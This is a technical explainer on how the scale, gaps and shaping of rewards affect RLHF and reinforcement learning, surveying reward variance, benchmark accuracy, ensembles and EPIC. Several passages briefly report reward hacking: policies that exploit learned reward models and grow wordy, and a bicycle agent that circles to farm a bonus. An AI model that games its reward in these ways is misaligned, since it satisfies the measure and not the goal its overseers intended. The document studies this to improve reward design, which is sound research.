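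This doesn't contradict the theorem of Nishimori and colleagues, which assumes that the ranking contains no errors. If the ranking is right, stretching the top gaps moves probability towards responses that really are the best. But the same transformation makes the policy far more likely to produce a few strange responses if the reward model wrongly ranks them at the top.

Existing reward models don't seem to have this problem in their raw form. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light-tailed scores. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only 0.02 or 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of 13. A stronger search might find worse cases.

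In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced each reward $r$ with $\operatorname{sign}(r)\,|r|^{k}$ for $k$ = 1, 6, 8 and 10 to make the rewards heavy-tailed while preserving every ranking. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps and scored its responses with a stronger reward model not used in training. With a KL penalty and $k$ above 1, the training reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the stronger reward model's score rose at first and then collapsed.

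Replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence prevented the collapse. For an order $\alpha > 1$, this is

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}\right].$$

Rényi divergence averages a power of the probability ratio, while KL divergence averages its logarithm, so a large increase in the probability of one rare response raises Rényi divergence much more. Raising a response from one in a million to 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.08 but a Rényi divergence of 4.6 at order 2. With orders from 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and then levelled off.

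The experiment shows that changing only the gaps can make an otherwise stable run collapse. It is less clear whether this happens through the mechanism in Kwa and colleagues' proof. Standard GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which limits the size of any advantage. If A, B and C have rewards of 256, 1 and 0, their advantages are 1.41, −0.70 and −0.71, so the eighth power mainly erases the difference between B and C. The Rényi divergence is also never smaller than the KL divergence, and Zhang and colleagues used the same coefficient for both, so part of the added stability may come from a stronger penalty.

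Engineers can also transform rewards to remove a heavy tail. Applying any bounded function to the individual rewards rules out Kwa and colleagues' construction, though applying it to the average reward doesn't help. But if extreme outcomes matter, bounding the reward is a mistake. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one if both lay beyond the limit.

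## Equal accuracy, different training results

Engineers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, but two equally accurate reward models can produce quite different policies. Sometimes the two models rank all responses the same way and differ only in the gaps between their scores. More often, they get the same share of benchmark pairs right but rank other responses differently, which the benchmark doesn't detect. Measuring the effect of the gaps requires training runs that hold the ranking fixed, and there are few of those.

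### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues connect the gaps to the speed of training through the reward variance. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, this is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\, y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big],$$

or half the average squared gap between two independent responses from the policy. A constant added to all rewards for the prompt drops out, and doubling the rewards multiplies the variance by four.

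The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward, because only gaps between likely responses contribute much to it. Under (2, 1.9, 0), a policy that produces A and B equally often has a reward variance of 0.0025, while a policy that produces B and C equally often has a variance of 0.90. Under (2, 0.1, 0), which ranks the responses the same way, the two variances are swapped.

Low variance makes the objective flat, meaning that small changes to the policy's parameters barely change the average reward. This is easy to see for a policy with one logit per response. The slope of the average reward $\bar r$ with respect to the logit of $y$ is $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)$, so the squared length of the gradient is

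$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2 \big(r(y) - \bar r\big)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}.$$

If the policy produces A, B and C equally often, rewards of (2, 1, 0) give a gradient with a squared length of 0.22 and a reward variance of 0.67. With rewards of (0.02, 0.01, 0), both are 10,000 times smaller. The KL penalty doesn't increase the gradient at the start of training, because the penalty's own gradient is zero where the policy equals the reference.

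A small gradient at the start doesn't yet prove slow training, since the gradient might grow after a few steps. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives of the objective are also small when the variance is low, which prevents this. For any language model that produces tokens through the usual softmax, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

$$C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

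The constant $C$ depends on the size of the increase, the KL coefficient, the maximum length of a response and the network. The bound applies to an increase in any reward, including the true reward that the reward model approximates. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. With one logit per response (a "tabular" policy), the exponent is −1/2 and the same cut raises the minimum time about 32-fold.

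This is a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. *MMR1* (2025) gives a partial converse for plain REINFORCE, where the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. The factor depends on the model and may be tiny. For example, for a tabular policy with $N$ equally likely responses, the squared gradient norm is the variance divided by $N$.

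### Accurate but slow

The main theorem in Razin and colleagues' paper shows that, for any starting tabular policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward rises arbitrarily slowly during training, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises quickly.

The accurate reward ranks every response correctly, but all its scores fall within a tiny interval. The inaccurate one gives a score of 1 to a single good response and scores near zero to all the others, which it can rank in exactly the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, this reward may rank only 0.2% of pairs correctly, those that include the good response. Yet the policy learns to produce that response in a time at most inversely proportional to the response's starting probability.

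A more detailed version of the theorem covers almost any two accuracies, so it shows that accuracy doesn't control training speed, not that more accurate reward models tend to train policies slowly. A further theorem shows that which reward model trains faster can depend on the starting policy. For some pairs of reward models, each trains one family of policies quickly and another arbitrarily slowly.

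These results assume exact gradients and very small steps. They also depend on the reward's scale, although an engineer could multiply a compressed reward by a large constant. Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and found the same trends. They suggest that when the gradient is small, its estimate is mostly noise, which scaling amplifies. A simpler explanation may be that they trained with Adam, which cancels most of the effect of a constant factor.

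### Compressing the gaps of a perfect reward

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed a true reward they could compute, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They relabelled the UltraFeedback dataset with ArmoRM and used 80% of the prompts to train reward models and the rest to train the policy. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open language model that they had first fine-tuned on example answers.

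The experiment compared six rewards. Five were trained reward models, which differed in the share of prompts, from 0% to 100%, whose training pairs came from the policy itself ("on-policy") instead of from UltraFeedback. The sixth was a copy of the true reward with the same rankings but smaller gaps.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
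|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed copy | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The policy then trained with RLOO on two responses per prompt, for three passes over the prompts (the software counts these as six epochs because it counts by updates). Training on the compressed copy raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, a learned reward model worked better than the true reward.

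Only the comparison between the true reward and its compressed copy holds the ranking fixed, because the learned models also rank responses differently. Razin and colleagues made the copy by multiplying the rewards by 0.001 on half of the prompts and leaving the other half unchanged. This reduced the variance on the affected prompts by a factor of a million, so those prompts contributed almost nothing to the reward part of the update. One would expect training on half the prompts to progress more slowly.

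The experiment scaled rewards differently across prompts but kept the relative sizes of the gaps within each prompt. It therefore doesn't test a change like that from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 1.9, 0). Adam couldn't correct for the different scales because no single factor restores the rewards for both halves of the prompts. Razin and colleagues report similar trends with other compression factors and other shares of prompts.

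### What the normalisation does

Comparing variances makes sense only if the rewards share a scale. Razin and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 500 prompts and computed one mean and one standard deviation for each reward function over all 5,000 responses. Throughout training, they subtracted this mean from the function's rewards and divided the result by the standard deviation.

The standard deviation includes differences between prompts, such as a higher average score for gardening answers than for tax answers. After normalisation, the reward variance is therefore roughly the share of all variation that lies within prompts, about 26% for the true reward and 63% for the model trained only on on-policy pairs. This share depends on the per-prompt constants that comparisons leave undetermined. If the variance is 1 within prompts and 1 between their averages, the share is 50%. Raising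 the variance between averages to 9 lowers the share to 10% and shrinks every normalised gap between answers to the same prompt. RLOO cancels a constant added to all of a prompt's rewards, but with this normalisation such constants change the scale of the rewards.

A replication with the smaller Pythia-1B avoided the problem by dividing each reward by the square root of its average variance within prompts, and the broad pattern held. However, this gives every reward the same average variance during training, so the theorem's bound no longer distinguishes them. Something else must contribute to the differences, perhaps how evenly the variance is spread over the prompts.

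The replications also help check the main correlations. Each row below gives correlations across six rewards after one epoch. The last column uses an average of reward variance and accuracy as the predictor.

| Experiment | Variance and gain in the training reward | Variance and gain in true reward | Variance plus accuracy and gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
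| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, second normalisation | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The main experiment looks like the favourable case. With six rewards, a correlation of 0.83 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.98. The numbers in the first column are high partly by construction, because wider gaps make the same change of policy produce a larger gain in the training reward. Accuracy alone did worse in the main experiment, where its correlation with the gain in true reward was −0.28 on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback's. These correlations are negative partly because the experiment included a perfectly accurate but deliberately compressed reward.

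These results concern speed over a short run. With longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall, as the policy learns to produce responses that score well for bad reasons (reward hacking). Policies trained on perfectly accurate rewards also had a much lower KL divergence from the starting model at a given level of true reward. So a compressed reward can be slow per step and still compare well at equal KL divergence.

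### Four public reward models under RLOO and GRPO

Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models, for two epochs each. The table gives the gain in true reward, with each reward model's score on RewardBench in the first row:

| Policy and algorithm | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Score on RewardBench) | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
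| Pythia-1B, RLOO | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-1B, GRPO | 0.067 | 0.131 | 0.101 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, RLOO | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 0.281 | 0.290 | 0.274 | 0.279 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, RLOO | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRPO | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.139 | 0.140 |

The reward model with the best benchmark score came first only for the Instruct policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gain in its own reward. But it was the least accurate, and little of that gain carried over to the true reward.

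For Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B had a clear lead under RLOO, but under GRPO all four results were within the noise. GRPO should reduce differences that come from reward scale, since it divides by the spread of rewards within each group. If these runs also used two responses per prompt, as the RLOO runs did, the advantages were always +1 and −1, regardless of the size of the gap between the two rewards.

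Running GRPO on the compressed copy would be the cleanest test of whether the slowdown comes from the reward or the optimiser, but Razin and colleagues didn't do this. GRPO's division should restore most of the compressed gaps, so the copy should train about as fast as the original.

### Stalling at a mediocre response

Reward variance can't be the whole explanation. Take a tabular policy that produces A 1% of the time, B 79% and C 20%, and compare two rewards with the same ranking:

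| | (2, 1.9, 0) | (2, 0.1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Gradient for A's logit | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| Gradient for B's logit | 0.299 | 0.001 |
| Probability of A at first | Falls | Rises |

Training on the reward with fifteen times the variance initially makes the best response, A, rarer. B's reward is well above the policy's average and B is already common, so the gradient raises B's logit about 60 times as fast as A's. Once the policy produces B nearly all the time, the reward variance is close to zero and progress towards A is very slow.

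*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a stall can last arbitrarily long. If the best response starts with a small enough probability $p$, training on the true reward takes a time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$. Lowering the mediocre response's reward to the minimum reduces this to at most order $1/p$. Ignoring constants, the guaranteed speedup is only about 2.9 times when $p$ is one in a million, though the actual speedup may be larger. The proof assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and a simple policy in which no two responses share features.

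In the simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. The policy first concentrated on the mediocre response and stagnated. Lowering that response's reward to −1 made the policy move directly to the best one. This change ties the mediocre response with the worst ones, but a reward of −0.99 would preserve the original ranking and should work almost as well.

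A reward model that underrates mediocre responses can train a policy better than the true reward would. Shang and colleagues call such errors beneficial. Other errors are benign, such as a wrong score for a response that the policy almost never produces.

A similar effect appeared in language models. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained with GRPO to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, half points sometimes led the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward let it learn both. In some other cases, half points worked and the stricter reward failed.

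### Twenty-five reward models with one score

In every case so far where only the gaps between rewards changed, someone changed them on purpose. Separately trained reward models usually rank responses differently too, even when their benchmark scores match. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gave the first thorough demonstration of this.

Researchers pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, again with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. These models had nearly identical accuracy on held-out pairs. The largest averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on helpfulness (standard deviation 0.6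 points).

Two reward models can be equally accurate and still rank many pairs differently. If each ranks 70% of pairs correctly, they could disagree on as many as 60% of them.

Eisenstein and colleagues used each reward model to select the best of 16 responses. Two models from different pretraining runs selected different responses more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards, so differences in the gaps between rewards can't explain this. Reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the selected response markedly lower than the model that had selected it, so the disagreements weren't just between equally good responses. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model scored the response higher than those from other runs did, presumably because they shared some of the selecting model's errors.

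During RLHF on the summarisation task, Eisenstein and colleagues regularly sampled five summaries per post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty, and was lower between models from different pretraining runs. The preference data constrain how reward models rank responses like those in the data, but training moves the policy towards other kinds of responses. Statisticians call this underspecification, meaning that many models fit the data equally well but differ elsewhere.

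Combining several reward models into an ensemble should help if their errors differ, but some methods of combining them require the models to share a common zero. Suppose three reward models give A and B scores of (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3). The median is 1 for A and 0 for B, so A wins. Adding 10 to the second model's scores and 5 to the third's doesn't change how any model ranks A and B, but the scores become (1, 0), (11, 10) and (5, 8). The medians are now 5 for A and 8 for B, so B wins. Taking the minimum has the same problem, because it mostly reflects whichever model has the lowest constant. Averaging doesn't have this problem, because the constants raise the averages for A and B by the same amount.

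Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on $(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r))^2$ during reward-model training. The penalty pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero, as 1 and −1 do, which fixes the reward's offset for each prompt without shrinking the gap between the scores. Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles from a single run, and both did better than one model. Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking, because all their members shared some errors. For example, policies trained for summary quality still became too wordy.

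Changing the base model visibly changes a reward model's scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) discusses two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Gemma and the other from Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues found the same tendencies in the base models' own word probabilities, and reproduced them when they trained reward models with identical data and settings. This evidence comes from scores for single words, so it doesn't show how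 much the base model affects scores for longer answers.

### Whether benchmark scores predict trained policies

A benchmark can predict a reward model's performance well in one use and badly in another. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, against two uses. In the benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions.

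The relationship between a reward model's benchmark score and the resulting policy's performance was much weaker for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, with 17 reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks, and a version trained by DPO averaged 60.3. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but the policies trained with reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all roughly matched the DPO version. This comparison used the best checkpoint across a variety of settings, which would hide differences in training speed like those Razin and colleagues describe.

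Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used for PPO. In these cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. Either wrong rankings of the policy's own responses or low reward variance for that policy could cause this, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Malik and colleagues advise engineers to copy the recipe of a good reward model rather than simply download the top-ranked one.

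Accuracy was also a weak guide to policy gradient training in more recent tests. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared accuracy with the gain in true reward. They also tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a misranking as an error if the wrongly favoured response still scores below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to make such a response more common. This version usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4. Measuring accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts made the predictions much worse.

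*R-Align* (2026) reports a similar figure for reward models that write out their judgements. On one benchmark, their accuracies fell between 73% and 76%, and accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with the trained policies' performance. A score that also took into account whether the judge's reasoning was sound correlated considerably better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that its own test of individual users' preferences tracked best-of-n and PPO results more closely than other benchmarks did. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found a negative correlation between top models' scores on the original RewardBench and their results in RLHF.

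Nearly all of these benchmarks score only rankings. One part of RewardBench 2, called Ties, also scores gaps. Its questions have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model passes if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A model that gives red 5, green 4.5 and brown 1 passes, while one that gives them 5, 2 and 1 fails despite ranking them identically. Scores on Ties correlated less with best-of-16 results than scores on most other parts of the benchmark. But best-of-16 picks the highest-scoring answer regardless of the gaps, so that comparison can't show whether sensible gaps make a reward model better for training.

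## Rewards spread over many steps

All the rewards discussed so far arrive once, at the end of a response. In a game, a robot task or a long job for a software agent, reward can arrive at every step. Designers can then move reward between steps without changing which behaviour is best. But adding the same constant to every step can stop an agent from ever finishing a task it would otherwise have finished.

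Researchers describe such tasks as Markov decision processes. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment moves to a next state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$, and the agent receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, and its return is

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Writing a response also fits this description. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, every reward except the last is zero, and $\gamma$ is normally 1.

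### Moving reward between steps

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to change the reward at every step without changing the optimal policy. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential. At each step, add the discounted potential of the next state and subtract the potential of the current one:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

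Along a path of three steps from $s_0$ to $s_3$, the additions contribute

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potentials of $s_1$ and $s_2$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the episode ends at $s_3$, the potential there must be zero, a condition Skalse and colleagues include in their definition. If the task never ends, the last term shrinks to zero as the path gets longer. In both cases only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the agent can't affect because it doesn't choose where it starts.

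Suppose an agent in a corridor starts three steps from a goal worth 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The potential is minus the number of steps to the goal, so it runs −3, −2, −1, 0. The three steps forward then earn extra rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, which add up to 3 after discounting. If the agent steps back once along the way, it gets an extra reward of −0.7 on that step, but its discounted extra rewards still add up to 3. The return of the direct path rises from 0.81 to 3.81 and that of the detour from 0.66 to 3.66, so the direct path still has the higher return.

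A simpler bonus of 1 for every step forward, with no penalty for stepping back, doesn't have this property. An agent that takes the direct path then earns 3.52, while one that moves back and forth between the first two squares forever earns 5.26. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal similarly rode in loops to collect its bonus repeatedly.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of addition is safe in every environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) states that, as a consequence, for any other addition there is some reward and some environment in which none of the new optimal policies was optimal before. Adding a constant per prompt is a special case of shaping, with a potential of $-b(x)$ for the bare prompt and zero afterwards.

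Shaping can still make a task easier or harder to learn. The most helpful potential is the optimal value of each state, meaning the highest expected return from that state. In the corridor these values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With them as the potential, every step forward has a reward of 0 and a step back from the second square has a reward of −0.17, so the agent only has to pick the action with the highest immediate reward. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano, 2026) studies algorithms that adjust the reward this way, step by step, until such a greedy policy is optimal.

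Nobody knows the optimal values in advance, so designers use guesses. Ng and colleagues reported that potentials based on distances and subgoals greatly reduced learning time. On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in learning speed, though the results depended much less on the scale of potential-based terms than on the scale of ordinary bonuses.

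Algorithms with a learned value function respond to shaping in much the same way as they respond to constants. With the shaped reward and a value function $V$, the one-step error in PPO is

$$R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s) = R + \gamma\,(V+\Phi)(s') - (V+\Phi)(s).$$

So shaping the reward has the same effect on the first updates as adding $\Phi$ to the value function's initial predictions. A good potential makes those predictions more accurate, and a bad one adds an error that differs from state to state.

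### A constant at every step

In a task that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step raises every return by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Gleave and colleagues point out that this is shaping with a constant potential of $c/(\gamma - 1)$. The argument fails if the agent can end the episode, because a terminal state must have a potential of zero.

Suppose that in the corridor the agent can also quit on its first step for a reward of 0, or wander forever without reaching the goal. The returns are:

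| Reward | Quit at once | Walk to the goal | Wander forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | **0.81** | 0 |
| Plus 1 per step | 1 | 3.52 | **10** |
| Minus 1 per step | **−1** | −1.90 | −10 |
| Plus 1 per step, but plus 10 on a step that ends the episode | 10 | **10.81** | 10 |

With +1 per step, the agent lingers to keep collecting it. With −1 per step, it quits, because even on a successful walk the penalties add up to more than the reward. The last row is true potential shaping. The final reward of 10 makes up for the 1 per step the agent would have earned later, and every return rises by 10.

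The constant matters only if it is large enough relative to the task's rewards. If the goal were worth 10 instead of 1, walking to it would still be the best choice with either constant.

This problem appeared in imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations. In the adversarial version, a second network (the discriminator) estimates the probability $D$ that a given step came from the expert instead of the agent, and the algorithm turns $D$ into a reward. One common formula, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive, while another, $\log D$, is always negative. Many implementations stop adding rewards when an episode ends, which amounts to a reward of zero from then on. The first formula therefore favours long episodes and the second favours short ones, whatever the expert did.

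Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced this bias to how standard implementations handle absorbing states, the states that an episode cannot leave. A positive reward helps an agent that should stay upright as long as possible, even if the discriminator has learned nothing, but it hinders an agent that should finish quickly. They correct this by learning a reward for the absorbing states too, so that ending an episode no longer has an automatic value of zero.

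Park, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming*, make the same distinction for offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed dataset. Their policy update divides an action's estimated value by the average size of the advantages. They prove that in continuing tasks this update is the same for a reward $r$ and for $c\,r + b$, with $c > 0$. An older update divides by the average size of the values, so it changes with $b$. The effect of $b$ can be large, since at $\gamma = 0.995$ adding 1 to the reward at each step adds 200 to every value.

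The proof requires that the task has no true end and that the algorithm doesn't treat a time limit as one. "With true terminals a reward shift changes the optimal policy," they write, though a small shift may not, as the corridor shows. In their experiments on ten simulated robot tasks, dividing by the advantages instead of the values raised average success from 29.5% to 49.3%. This changed the normalisation but not the reward, so the gain may not come from invariance to a shift.

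A language model's policy determines when a response ends, so adding a positive constant to the reward for each token rewards longer responses. Suppose responses A, B and C have total rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and lengths of 100, 300 and 100 tokens. Adding 0.01 per token changes the totals to 3, 4 and 1, which puts B ahead of A.

### What comparisons of trajectories reveal

Labellers can compare trajectories just as they compare responses. Assuming unlimited data and labellers who judge by the return, Skalse and colleagues work out exactly what these comparisons leave undetermined about the reward function. They distinguish whole trajectories from fragments, which can start and stop anywhere.

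| What labellers compare | What remains undetermined | Enough for an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments, with Bradley-Terry noise | Rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Whole trajectories, with Bradley-Terry noise | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; rewards of steps the agent can never reach | Yes |
| Gambles over whole trajectories, without errors | The same, plus one positive scale factor | Yes |
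| Fragments, without errors | Scale and impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps zero at zero and preserves the order of single-step rewards | Not always |
| Whole trajectories, without errors | At least everything that gambles leave open | Not always |

Noisy comparisons of fragments reveal the most about the reward because a fragment can be a single step or empty. An empty fragment has a return of zero, so if labellers prefer a step to an empty fragment 73% of the time, that step's reward must be 1. The comparisons therefore determine even the level of the reward.

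Real labellers rarely get such questions. If they compare only clips of equal length, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both returns by the same amount and leaves their choices unchanged. Their comparisons therefore fit the first three rewards in the corridor table equally well, although the three have different optimal policies.

Whole trajectories reveal less because shaping moves reward along a path without changing the comparison. The potential must be the same at every starting state, since otherwise shaping would change comparisons between trajectories with different starts. (Labellers who compare responses only to the same prompt never make that kind of comparison, which is why they leave a separate constant open for each prompt.)

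Shaping, a positive scale factor and the rewards of unreachable steps don't affect which policy is optimal, so the first three data sources in the table are sufficient. If training also includes an entropy bonus with a fixed weight, which rewards the policy for being random, the optimal policy depends on the scale of the reward, as it does under a KL penalty. Gambles are then no longer sufficient.

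### Random outcomes

An error-free ranking of trajectories is enough to identify the best policy if the environment is deterministic and the agent always starts in the same state. The agent can then choose any possible trajectory, including the one ranked highest. If outcomes are random, the agent chooses between gambles over trajectories, and the ranking may not determine which gamble is better, as in the earlier coin toss between A and C.

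*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. If setting off leads to a crash 10% of the time, its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the best policy is to drive. If a crash has a return of −200 instead, the three trajectories keep their order, but the expected return of setting off falls to −11, so the best policy is to stay parked. A labeller who ranks the trajectories perfectly gives the same answers in both cases.

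A language model that only writes text is in a deterministic environment, because adding a given token to a given text always has the same result. When an agent searches the web or negotiates with people, the same action can have different results, so its environment is not deterministic.

### A new environment

Random outcomes can also make two reward functions equivalent in only one environment. Suppose an action leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 in either room, and another gives 3 in the red room and −1 in the blue one. Both average 1, so they give every policy the same expected return. Skalse and colleagues call such a change $S'$-redistribution, because it redistributes reward among the possible next states.

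If the agent moves to a building where the action leads to the red room 90% of the time, the first reward still averages 1 but the second averages 2.6. If another action is worth 2, the agent should take it under the first reward but not under the second.

The difference can be arbitrarily large. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward, and any target value for each action whose outcome probabilities have changed, there is a reward that is equivalent to the true one in the old environment and whose average for each of those actions in the new environment equals its target. In the example, rewards of 124.75 for the red room and −122.75 for the blue room still average 1 in the old building but average 100 in the new one.

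This is a serious problem for learning a reward from demonstrations, since an optimal policy depends only on the averages. Comparisons of trajectories are less affected, because the labeller sees which room the agent entered. The result also applies only to rewards that depend on the next state, since there is nothing to redistribute if the reward depends only on the current state and action.

Even comparisons do not determine the rewards of steps that were impossible during training. A reward that only matches the right optimal policy in one environment may produce the wrong policy in another. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that learns to prefer A to C and C to B, while its user prefers A to B and B to C. The agent behaves perfectly while A is available, but if A becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. Potential shaping is much safer because it preserves the optimal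 policies whatever the transition probabilities, provided that the discount and the terminal states stay the same.

### EPIC

Subtracting one reward from another is a poor way to compare them, since equivalent rewards may have very different numbers. Gleave and colleagues' measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes shaping first and scale second. It starts by replacing each reward with a canonical version:

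$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The states $S$ and $S'$ and the action $A$ are independent draws from fixed distributions. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$ to a step's reward and subtracts the same amount from the average reward of the steps that leave $s'$, so the two cancel. The potential of $s$ cancels in the same way. All shaped versions of a reward therefore have the same canonical version.

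The second stage computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of steps and turns it into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant does not change it.

For three equally weighted responses to one prompt, only EPIC's correlation stage affects the distance. The distance from (2, 1, 0) is 0 for (12, 11, 10) and (4, 2, 0). It is 0.24 for both (2, 1.9, 0) and (2, 0.1, 0), which are 0.46 from each other. EPIC can therefore distinguish between rewards that have the same accuracy on every pair.

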